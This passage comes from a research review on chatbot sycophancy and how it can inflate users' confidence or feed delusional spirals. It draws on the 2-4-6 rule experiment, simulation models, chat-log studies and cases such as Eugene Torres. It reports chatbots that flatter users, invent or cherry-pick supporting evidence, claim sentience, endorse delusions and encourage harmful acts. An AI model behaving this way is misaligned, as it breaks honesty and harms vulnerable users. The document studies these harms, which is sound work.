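The cancellation works only if people state hypotheses in proportion to belief. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) had earlier used the same algebra to study how languages change, in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, which models a chain of learners who each learn a language from what the previous one said. If learners choose among languages in proportion to belief, the chain drifts back to the biases they all started with, whatever the first learner heard. If each learner picks the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much information passes from one to the next.

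Chatbot users can be misled further if they always state the rule they think likelier, rather than choosing between rules in proportion to their belief in each. Suppose all 100 users lean 60 to 40 towards the narrow rule. They all state it and receive a stepped triple, so their average belief in it rises from 60% to 88%. The average now moves towards whichever rule was more popular at the start, instead of staying the same. Griffiths and Kalish note that people in learning experiments do tend to choose in proportion to belief, but someone telling a chatbot about a hunch may be more inclined to name her favourite.

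The user must also believe that the examples come from the true process. If she knew that the chatbot was matching its triples to her guess, she would expect 8-10-12 whichever rule was true and would learn nothing from it. Her only error is this false belief about the source, and people can correct it. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users who expect slanted advice can allow for the slant.

### The experiment

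Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and had them play a rule discovery game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants first saw 2-4-6, wrote down what they thought the rule was, and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them a second sequence and a third, and they answered again after each. Unlike the students in 1960, they never proposed sequences of their own. The change in confidence from the first rating to the third therefore reflects only the two sequences the chatbot supplied.

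The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version was instructed to show sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the real rule, and the disconfirming version to show sequences that fitted the rule but not the guess. The random version took its sequences from a prepared list of even numbers, whatever the participant had said. The default version had no instructions on how to choose sequences. Neither did the agreeable version, but it was instructed to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically.

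| Version | Possible sequence after the guess "increases by two" | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | Left to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who found the rule did not differ reliably between the confirming and disconfirming versions, but confidence clearly did. The same was true among people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

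Random sequences helped participants more than sequences chosen to contradict them, possibly because a contradicting sequence can still fit another wrong guess. For example, 2-8-14 refutes "increases by two" but still goes up in equal steps, so a participant can switch to "increases by the same amount" and be wrong again. A random sequence such as 14-2-38 is neither ascending nor evenly spaced, so it rules out both guesses.

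The default chatbot raised confidence by only about five points, and the ratings suggest that most of the overconfidence was there before it had shown anyone a sequence. Confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, and since ratings can't go below zero, that group must have started at about 57 or more on average. The other groups gave their first ratings after seeing the same three numbers, so they should have started at about the same level. If so, the default group finished at around 62 or above, although only 6% of them were right. The chatbot did more harm by leaving out sequences that would have lowered their confidence than by adding those five points.

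Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming versions were statistically equivalent. They counted two groups as equivalent if the difference was reliably smaller than a set margin, which was 11.3 points for confidence. That margin is twice the default chatbot's whole effect, so a rise of 5.4 points would count as equivalent to no rise. The default chatbot clearly resembled the confirming version much more than the random one, but the test can't show that it was just as confirming.

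### How far the result reaches

In the random group, 16.1% of people left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because the random sequences were frustrating. These dropouts are too few to explain the results. If they had all kept their first rating, the random group's average rating would still have fallen by about 48 points. If a similar share left before naming a final rule, and none of them would have found it, the group's success rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the rate with the default chatbot.

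About seven in ten people failed even with random sequences. They saw only two extra sequences, and another AI model graded their answers strictly, marking "even numbers in rising order" wrong because it added a condition to "even numbers". The experiment shows that ordinary people respond to selected examples in the direction the analysis predicts, but it doesn't show correct reasoners being misled, because an ideal reasoner should have done better even under these conditions. People with a simple bias towards their first idea might have responded in much the same way.

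A more serious limitation is that the study had no group without AI. Even the random sequences came through a chatbot, so the comparison shows that the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't show that people would have been better off without the chatbot. People who rated the same guess three times without a chatbot might also have become a few points more confident. On the other hand, people free to test their own triples might have easily beaten the default group, since a single odd triple would have refuted "increases by two".

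It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was flattering its users. People who used the agreeable version, which was instructed to flatter, did no worse than those who used the default. Of the agreeable version's users, 11.8% found the rule, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Language models also favour confirming examples when they have no user to agree with. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 models play a version of the 2-4-6 task alone, with up to 45 turns to propose triples and guess the rule. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it, with ratios ranging from about one breaking triple for every seven fitting ones to about five for every seven. Models that proposed breaking triples more often tended to find the rule more often. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), another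 set of rule-discovery games for language models, a high share of positive tests was also associated with failure.

The chatbot in the experiment may therefore have shown 8-10-12 because it was testing the participant's guess the way most people test ideas. Batista and Griffiths leave the cause open. They suggest that a chatbot may treat a stated guess as a request for verification, or may follow the user's direction to keep the conversation coherent. The effect on the user would be the same in each case, but a developer who removed only the flattery might still have a chatbot that chooses examples to fit the user's guess.

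The puzzle also differs from most of what people discuss with chatbots. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work, had no attachment to their guesses and lost nothing by being wrong. Batista and Griffiths point out that beliefs about politics or social life may be harder to shift because people hold them more firmly, or easier to reinforce because developers train chatbots to avoid giving offence. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain ran, confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between the frankest and most agreeable versions of the chatbot. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But confidence rose even among people who talked to the frank version, which suggests that discussing an opinion with a frank chatbot may also make people surer of it.

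## When does a conversation become self-reinforcing?

Participants in the number puzzle saw only two sequences from the chatbot before giving a final answer. Real conversations can run to hundreds of messages, and each reply can change what the person says, which then shapes the next reply. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process to find out how often a perfectly rational user would become nearly certain of something false.

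### Four steps per round

The model concerns a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, but the user starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks in proportion to her belief, as Batista and Griffiths also assume.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, which could be two of the day's headlines. Each headline favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
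3. The chatbot reports one headline. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and makes one up if neither headline suits.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

The chatbot only agrees with the user's latest statement, without steering her towards either answer. Chandra and colleagues varied the rate of this sycophancy from 0 (never) to 1 (always) in steps of 0.1. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting and counted a conversation as a spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false answer. At that level, they assume, she might act dangerously, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

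An impartial chatbot still produced a very small number of spirals, because a run of misleading headlines can occur by chance. The rate rose with sycophancy and was reliably above that baseline even at a sycophancy setting of 0.1. At a setting of 1, it reached one half, because the replies then carry no information about vaccines and the user is equally likely to become sure of either answer. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to whichever opinion she voices first, but that is only roughly right. She sometimes states the view she thinks less likely, and under the model's rules she ends up sure of the first opinion she voiced about three times in four.

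### Twelve agreeing replies

A trusting user gives every reply a likelihood ratio of 3/5 to 2/5, or 1.5. Suppose she keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot keeps agreeing. After 12 agreeing replies in a row, her odds are

1:1 × 1.5^12 ≈ 130:1, or a probability of just over 99%.

Now suppose that half the replies are automatic agreement and the other half are impartial. If vaccines were dangerous, she would hear agreement with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.8. If they were safe, she would hear it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.7. Each agreeing reply should therefore multiply her odds that vaccines are dangerous by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Twelve of them would raise even odds to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, and she would need 35 in a row to reach 99%.

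### The tipping point

In the full model, the user doesn't always repeat the same view, so the chatbot's agreement sometimes pushes her back towards the truth. Which way the replies push her on balance depends on how sure she already is. If s is the rate of sycophancy and p is her belief in the falsehood, then

chance that the next reply supports the falsehood = s × p + (1 − s) × 2/5.

Once this chance exceeds one half, the replies strengthen her belief in the error more often than they weaken it, and the effect grows as she becomes surer. This happens when her confidence p passes a tipping point of 0.4 + 0.1/s, where s is the rate of sycophancy. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, the tipping point is 50%, so any leaning reinforces itself. At a rate of 0.5 it is 60%, which she reaches after a single misleading reply, and the model's rules imply that roughly three in ten conversations end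 in a spiral. At a rate of 0.2 it is 90%. Below a rate of about 0.17 there is no tipping point. On average, the replies then move her towards the truth however convinced she is, and a spiral requires a chance run of misleading replies, which sycophancy makes somewhat more likely.

As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of sycophancy that ranged from 50% to 70% across several leading models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they wrongly agree, so no single figure will fit all of them.

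The impartial replies in the model serve as outside evidence. At a flattery rate of 0.5, half the replies are honest, but the user is still at considerable risk. Zenil and colleagues calculated a more optimistic result because they assumed a steady pull towards the outside data. In this model, the user treats each flattering reply as new evidence, so enough of them can outweigh the honest ones.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every setting above 0, because after random errors mislead a user, the next few are as likely to lead her back as further astray. At a setting of 1, its reports are equivalent to coin tosses, and about 23% of users would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for the sycophantic chatbot.

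### Two remedies

A chatbot that never makes things up can still reinforce a user's false belief. Chandra and colleagues modelled a "factual" sycophant, which can report only true headlines but picks the one that suits the user. If she says vaccines are dangerous, it can find a suitable headline unless both available headlines favour safety, which happens 36% of the time. A chatbot that always flatters her therefore supports the falsehood in 64% of its replies, compared with 40% for an impartial one.

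Because the chatbot has to contradict the user so often, the tipping point for constant flattery rises from 50% to 71%, and the share of users who spiral falls from half to about 15%, even if the conversation could go on indefinitely. But the trusting user still mistakes a selected headline for a random one, the same error that Batista and Griffiths studied with number sequences. In the simulations, spirals remained reliably more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at a setting of 0.1.

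The other remedy is to make the user suspect flattery. She knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but not how often this one is sycophantic, and she starts out considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply she revises her beliefs about both the vaccines and the chatbot. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the chart for such users only goes up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for trusting users.

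Her suspicion works best against constant agreement. If she keeps stating one view and hears 12 consecutive agreeing replies, she should be only 60% sure of it, while the trusting user would be 99% sure. Further unbroken agreement leaves her at 60%, because it also makes it more likely that the chatbot agrees with everything. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to detect. Automatic agreement never produces a contradiction, so each time the chatbot contradicts her, she has reason to trust it more and to give its later agreement more weight. This fits the simulations, in which spirals were reliably more common than at baseline for sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and became less common from 0.6 upwards.

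| Chatbot | User | Spirals compared with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Can make things up | Trusting | More common from a rate of 0.1, reaching 50% at a rate of 1 |
| True reports only | Trusting | More common from 0.1, but fewer than when it can make things up |
| Can make things up | Suspicious | More common from 0.1 to 0.5, but always under 1.5% |
| True reports only | Suspicious | More common from 0.2, but always under 1.5% |

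For the suspicious user, the factual chatbot was more dangerous than the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting among true reports is harder to detect statistically than inventing false ones. Another reason is that the factual chatbot's replies always carry some information. Even when it always flatters, it agrees with her 84% of the time if she is right and 64% if she is wrong. She is therefore correct to keep listening, but an unlucky run of headlines can still mislead her.

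Chandra and colleagues compare the suspicious user's position with a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. In the standard example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses one that flags all the guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows this, works out that a flagged defendant is guilty with probability one half, and convicts all 60. Knowing the prosecutor's strategy doesn't give the judge the information the investigation didn't collect. Similarly, the user can discount a flattering headline but can't recover the one the chatbot held back.

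The judge is still right about the odds, since half of those she convicts are guilty. The suspicious user is well calibrated too, so her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood can't exceed about 1% when averaged over all the rates of sycophancy she considers possible, though it is higher at some rates than at others. The trusting user who faces constant flattery always ends up 99% sure and is wrong half the time. Most of the harm in the model therefore comes from her mistaken trust in the source.

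The suspicious user is also an ideal that few people could match, because she knows exactly how flattery works and only has to learn how often it happens. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy grew sceptical, while others considered it valid or even welcome. They also warn that even a tiny rate of spirals could affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users. That is true, but they chose the model's numbers for plausibility rather than estimating them from data, so the model can't be used to estimate that rate.

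### The chatbot's side of the loop

Unlike the simulated chatbot, which starts afresh in every round, a real one generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this creates a second way for beliefs to be amplified. The chatbot validates a belief, the user restates it more strongly, and the stronger version shapes the chatbot's next reply. The paper calls this bidirectional belief amplification and compares it to folie à deux, a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce a delusion.

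In a simulation meant to illustrate a self-reinforcing conversation, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talked to each other for ten turns. One played the user, an employee with varying degrees of paranoia whose colleagues had gone to lunch without inviting them. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, more paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (coefficient 0.37), and more in a user message predicted more in the chatbot's next message (0.45), after controlling for how paranoid each side had already been. No human took part, and the same model played both roles and did the rating, so the experiment shows how one model responds to paranoid text, not how people do.

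The best evidence on real conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group centred at Stanford University. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 categories of behaviour and had a language model label every message. On a sample that people also labelled, the model matched the majority human label 78% of the time.

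More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as grandly significant, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation tended to be over 50% longer, and after either side expressed romantic interest, it tended to be more than twice as long. These are correlations, and an absorbed user might both prompt such messages and stay longer.

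One log contains a clear example of a closed loop. The user asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the text into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually told the user that the text had caused "emergent behavior". The apparent evidence of a mind was a response to the user's own prompt. Starting a new conversation didn't break the loop because the user carried the text from one chat to the next.

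In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Agnew and Lin (2026) tested whether users and chatbots influence each other. They fitted a statistical model to chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking, and a version with mutual influence fitted much better than one in which the human was the main driver. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The largest cumulative influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. Chandra and colleagues' model omits this self-influence, so it may understate how persistent a spiral becomes once the chatbot has adopted the user's idea.

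Longer histories also seem to make newer chatbots behave worse. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users in the same collection of logs and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply at each turn. GPT-5.4 gave delusion-related replies, such as endorsing an implausible belief, 15.6% of the time. The original chatbots did so 86.2% of the time, but the researchers had picked those stretches for their harmful replies. A fairer baseline is the 50.3% rate for GPT-4o when they ran it again on the same stretches. Progress was uneven, and one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 still had a rate of about 70%.

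Adding another 100 earlier messages as context raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-related replies by about four percentage points, even after controlling for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. With another 350 messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The new replies never became part of the later conversation, so the test shows how readily a model joins an existing spiral but not whether it would have started one.

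### Eugene Torres

In 2025, The New York Times reported one of the better-known cases, involving an accountant named Eugene Torres. According to Chandra and colleagues' summary, Torres had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office tasks early that year. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, but he survived. At one point he suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but the spiral continued.

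The chatbot clearly harmed Torres's decisions, since he acted on its advice about both the drug and his family. It is less clear how much it contributed to his belief. He was already taking ketamine, which can cause dissociation and a sense of unreality, and there is no way to know how those weeks would have gone without the drug or without the chatbot.

Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but he kept talking to it. PPC Land reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found agreement in 86% of the exchanges in Brooks's logs and flattery in 91%. The chatbot was very agreeable, but judging how weak its agreement was as evidence would also require knowing how often it would have agreed with a sound idea.

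*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) is a rarer kind of record, in which one of the two researchers studied their own case. This researcher designed an elaborate set of prompts for a commercial chatbot to help regulate their own thinking, and within 48 hours was handing decisions over to the chatbot and answering criticism with text it had written. The researcher had once programmed a small language model from scratch and could describe the problem accurately as it happened, but neither helped. The researcher began to recover when another person interrupted the exchange, and recovered after a long sleep with medication. The researcher also has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and had just been sleeping too little, and Cheng and Song say they can't rule out a hypomanic episode.

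### What selected cases cannot show

Moore and colleagues found their participants through a survey, a support group, word of mouth and journalists, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Every log in the study therefore contains delusions, so the sample can't show how common such spirals are. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, because its nine interviewees all identified themselves as having been through one. The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied some of the logs, had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, but nobody knows how many others went unreported, so dividing that count by the number of chatbot users would not give a meaningful rate. The large analysis of Claude conversations by Sharma, McCain and colleagues is better suited to estimating frequency, and it found that a severe potential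 for distorted beliefs was rare.

The logs also lack a comparison group of people who came to no harm, so we can't tell from the high overall rate of sycophancy whether it set these users apart. Some of the behaviour that Moore and colleagues count as sycophancy is ordinary, such as summarising what the user has just said, which made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages.

Causation is even harder to establish. Someone who is becoming ill may spend more time with a chatbot and bring more delusional ideas to it, and the log would look much the same if the chatbot had started the problem. The study had no official diagnoses or records of mental health outcomes. In Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, the study's first author, Jared Moore, describes the danger as one for a user "who is primed for delusion", which allows for a cause that came before the chatbot.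 Agnew and Lin's result helps somewhat, because the order of messages is evidence about who influenced whom. But everyone it covers developed delusions, so it can't show what would have happened to them without a chatbot.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* argues that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, their enormous popularity should have led to far more clinical cases. This is a reason to doubt a large effect, but a weaker reason to doubt a small one, which could cause many cases in total and still go unnoticed while nobody is counting them systematically. According to the paper, chatbots are more likely to aggravate existing problems, and Dohnány and colleagues also expect people who are already vulnerable to be at greatest risk.

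### Existential drift

In the same paper, two philosophers who write about psychiatry raise a deeper objection to everything above. They argue that long affirmation can change a person's sense of reality as well as their beliefs, an effect they call existential drift.

Their argument starts from the idea that people experience the world as objective partly because others see it from different positions and can correct them. A chatbot has no such position but converses as if it did, so its affirmation can feel like confirmation from another person. This matters little to someone with plenty of human company. An isolated person may come to rely on the chatbot for her sense of what is real and lose touch with the world other people share. She might notice the gap and start to doubt ordinary things, or she might not notice it because she still seems to share a world with somebody.

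Existential drift need not involve a delusion, which the paper argues is more than a false belief held with great certainty. The paper also rejects the comparison with folie à deux, because in the classic cases one partner was psychotic and passed the delusion to the other, whereas a chatbot isn't psychotic. The disagreement over this comparison is smaller than it looks, because Dohnány and colleagues say only that the loop resembles folie à deux, and that by a chatbot's "beliefs" they mean a role it is playing.

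If the objection is right, measuring confidence in one claim misses much of the harm. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model changes her mind about vaccines, but a reassuring headline always counts as evidence of safety, by the same amount. Someone undergoing existential drift might start to find the reassurance itself suspicious. More true headlines would then help her little, and renewed contact with other people might help more. The recovery Cheng and Song describe began when another person interrupted, which fits this account, but the end of a hypomanic episode could also explain it. The philosophers say their suggestions about how drift might unfold are speculative, and there is no scale yet for measuring it.

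## Do people become surer of themselves after talking with an agreeing chatbot?

Experiments can show how an agreeing chatbot affects ordinary users, which the delusion logs can't, because researchers randomly assign people to an agreeable chatbot or an alternative. In the main experiments, people were surer of themselves after agreement than after disagreement. The results differ on whether agreement also makes people surer than a neutral conversation or no conversation would.

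### Agreement about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with a chatbot, and rated both again. One group talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their view, another to a version instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, and a third to a version with no added instructions. The control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and the newer GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

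Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot raised attitude extremity (how far an opinion lies from the midpoint of the scale) by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and it also lowered certainty. People who talked to validating chatbots also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

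The unmodified GPT-4o did not significantly raise extremity, though the researchers had predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann read the study as finding no effect of standard models. That is a fair reading, but the study could have missed a small effect. Each group in the first experiment had only about 270 people, and even a chatbot explicitly instructed to agree raised extremity by less than three points, so an effect half that size from the default model would have been hard to distinguish from none. The rise described in the paper's title comes from chatbots that the researchers had instructed to agree, not from the product as people normally use it.

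The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Some chatbots offered facts that supported or opposed the person's view, while others validated or disagreed without offering facts. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the agreeing ones left people with more extreme views than the disagreeing ones did. Among those that gave none, agreement made no difference to how extreme people's views were, though validation made the conversations more enjoyable. These results fit Batista and Griffiths's 2-4-6 experiment, in which the choice of examples mattered a great deal and added enthusiasm made no clear difference.

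Readers can discount one-sided facts once they notice the slant, but participants mostly didn't notice it. They saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Rathje and colleagues warn that this failure to notice bias may create AI "echo chambers". Nguyen uses the term more narrowly, for groups that teach their members to distrust outsiders, whereas these participants seem to have already distrusted disagreement before talking to the chatbots.

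### Certainty, extremity and overconfidence

Suppose a woman rates her support for gun control at 70 on a 100-point scale. If a conversation moves her to 80, her attitude has become more extreme. If she stays at 70 but goes from fairly sure to very sure, she has become more certain, but her attitude is no more extreme. Neither change necessarily makes her overconfident. She may have learned something true and relevant, in which case she was not certain enough before.

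The political experiments show that agreement made people's views more certain and more extreme, but they don't show that people became overconfident. Showing overconfidence requires a measure of accuracy, and answers to a question such as whether to restrict guns can't be scored for accuracy because the question mixes facts with values. The finding about one-sided facts does give a reason to suspect overconfidence.

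The "better than average" ratings come closer to measuring overconfidence. Moore and Healy use the term "overplacement" for ranking oneself too high relative to others. Nobody tested the participants' intelligence or empathy, but random assignment to chatbots would have made the groups about equally intelligent and empathetic on average. A short political discussion can't have changed that, so if one group then rates itself higher than another, at least one of them must be wrong on average. The ratings alone can't show which, since the control group might have been too modest, but agreement did change how people rated themselves.

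### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

The participant experiments of Cheng and colleagues measured a more personal kind of confidence, the belief that one behaved well in a conflict. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers gave each of 1,605 people one of four posts from the Reddit forum. The forum had judged each post's writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or followed the forum's verdict. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how right their behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation, or change something about themselves.

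People who read the endorsing reply felt more in the right than those who read the critical one, by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. In their messages, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a criticism.

People have nothing at stake in imagined quarrels, so the third experiment used real ones. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who could not recall a conflict very similar to one of four types, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They chose types that were ambiguous enough for people's opinions to change and minor enough for the conversations to cause little distress. 800 people then discussed their conflict with a version of GPT-4o. Those who used the endorsing version felt 1.04 points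 more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends.

In the imagined disputes, these judgements did not depend on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Participants trusted the supposed AI less but were just as influenced by it. The content of the replies may matter more. In the live chats, the endorsing chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. People who hear only their own side may feel more in the right even without praise, much as one-sided facts shifted political opinions.

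Cheng and colleagues told one of the two live chatbots to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They also told the second chatbot "You believe that the user was in the wrong" and that the user's choices had made no sense.

Both chatbots' verdicts were therefore fixed before the user typed anything. Each gave the same verdict whether the user had behaved well or badly, so by the reasoning about likelihood ratios, neither verdict was evidence of how the user had behaved. Participants did not know about the instructions, and they described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

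### Compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the persuasion researcher Ben Tappin (2026) objects to readers concluding from this design that using chatbots makes people surer of themselves. The experiment shows that an endorsing chatbot leaves people surer than a condemning one does. Testing the broader claim would require comparing chatbot use with what people would have done otherwise. Many would have talked to a spouse, friend or colleague, who might well have taken their side. The finding that chatbots endorse people's actions far more often than humans do doesn't settle this, because those humans were mostly strangers on the internet and advice columnists.

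The published percentages imply that people in the live chats rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after endorsement and 4.2 after condemnation. The experiment does not show how much of that gap came from endorsement, or whether a friend would have had a larger effect. If people would have rated themselves at 5.0 after sleeping on the quarrel, endorsement raised their ratings by 0.2 and condemnation lowered them by 0.8. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2, endorsement accounts for the whole gap. If a loyal friend would have brought them to 5.6, the endorsing chatbot inflated their view of themselves less than the friend would have.

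The political experiments had a control group, so they give an idea of how much the choice of comparison matters. Compared with that group, agreement raised extremity by 2.68 points and disagreement lowered it by 2.28. A study that compared only the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots would have found a gap of nearly five points, almost twice the effect of agreement.

Tappin doesn't consider the study by Cheng and colleagues badly designed, and he says researchers already know the general point. Doctors test a new drug against the existing treatment for the same reason, since a drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than what patients already take. His argument also doesn't justify the extra confidence. If the baker's brother praises every plan she has, his praise and the chatbot's are equally weak evidence, and she will be overconfident whichever of them she listened to. The comparison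 helps determine how much of her overconfidence to blame on the chatbot.

It is also less of a problem when the question is how a company should build its chatbot, because the company is choosing between versions and needs to know how their effects differ. But no company is likely to release a chatbot that condemns everybody, so a more useful comparison would be with one that takes no side, which Cheng and colleagues did not include.

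### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, recruited 1,400 American adults, representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned each participant to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do real harm.

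All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which tends to agree by default, so leaving out the instruction to agree was not enough to make it neutral. For the neutral chatbot, the researchers had the model write a reply without telling it which side to take, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. For the challenging chatbot, they inserted a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

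After each conversation, people who used the agreeing chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. At the end, the agreeing and neutral groups had almost identical scores for intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one might be wrong. They also did not differ significantly in how far above average they rated themselves. The published figures make it unlikely that agreement raised those ratings by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the agreeing group rated themselves more highly against particular people in their lives, but chance could explain it.

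Ibrahim and colleagues studied conflicts in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who used the agreeing chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. Blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. But together with the findings on certainty, it suggests that a good part of the gap in the live chats came from the chatbot that condemned people.

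The "better than average" result is harder to reconcile with the political experiments, which found a rise. Rathje and colleagues' control group had talked about pets, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral group had discussed their own lives with an attentive listener, which might improve people's opinions of themselves. The effect may also fade, so a measurement right after a political chat would detect an increase that a survey at the end of three weeks could miss.

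A neutral chatbot is also an imperfect baseline if users read its replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, because a study using it is then partly comparing two kinds of approval. Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against this by removing validating language from the neutral chatbot. People felt less understood by it than by the agreeing one, so the two can't have seemed the same to them.

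After their conversations, people with the agreeing chatbot also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people in the other two groups. They became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The gap between these two ratings, on a seven-point scale, was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. Their satisfaction with their dealings with other people averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others.

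These effects matter for closed loops because friends and family are the people most likely to correct someone. Even if someone is no surer of her opinion, she has less protection against a mistake if she is more willing to act on the chatbot's advice and less inclined to ask her sister first. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in 95,000 messages from 1,015 participants in a longitudinal study. People who had talked to sycophantic or biased models asked the AI more often for a judgement or decision, rather than for information or help thinking a question through.

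### Would a friend have done the same?

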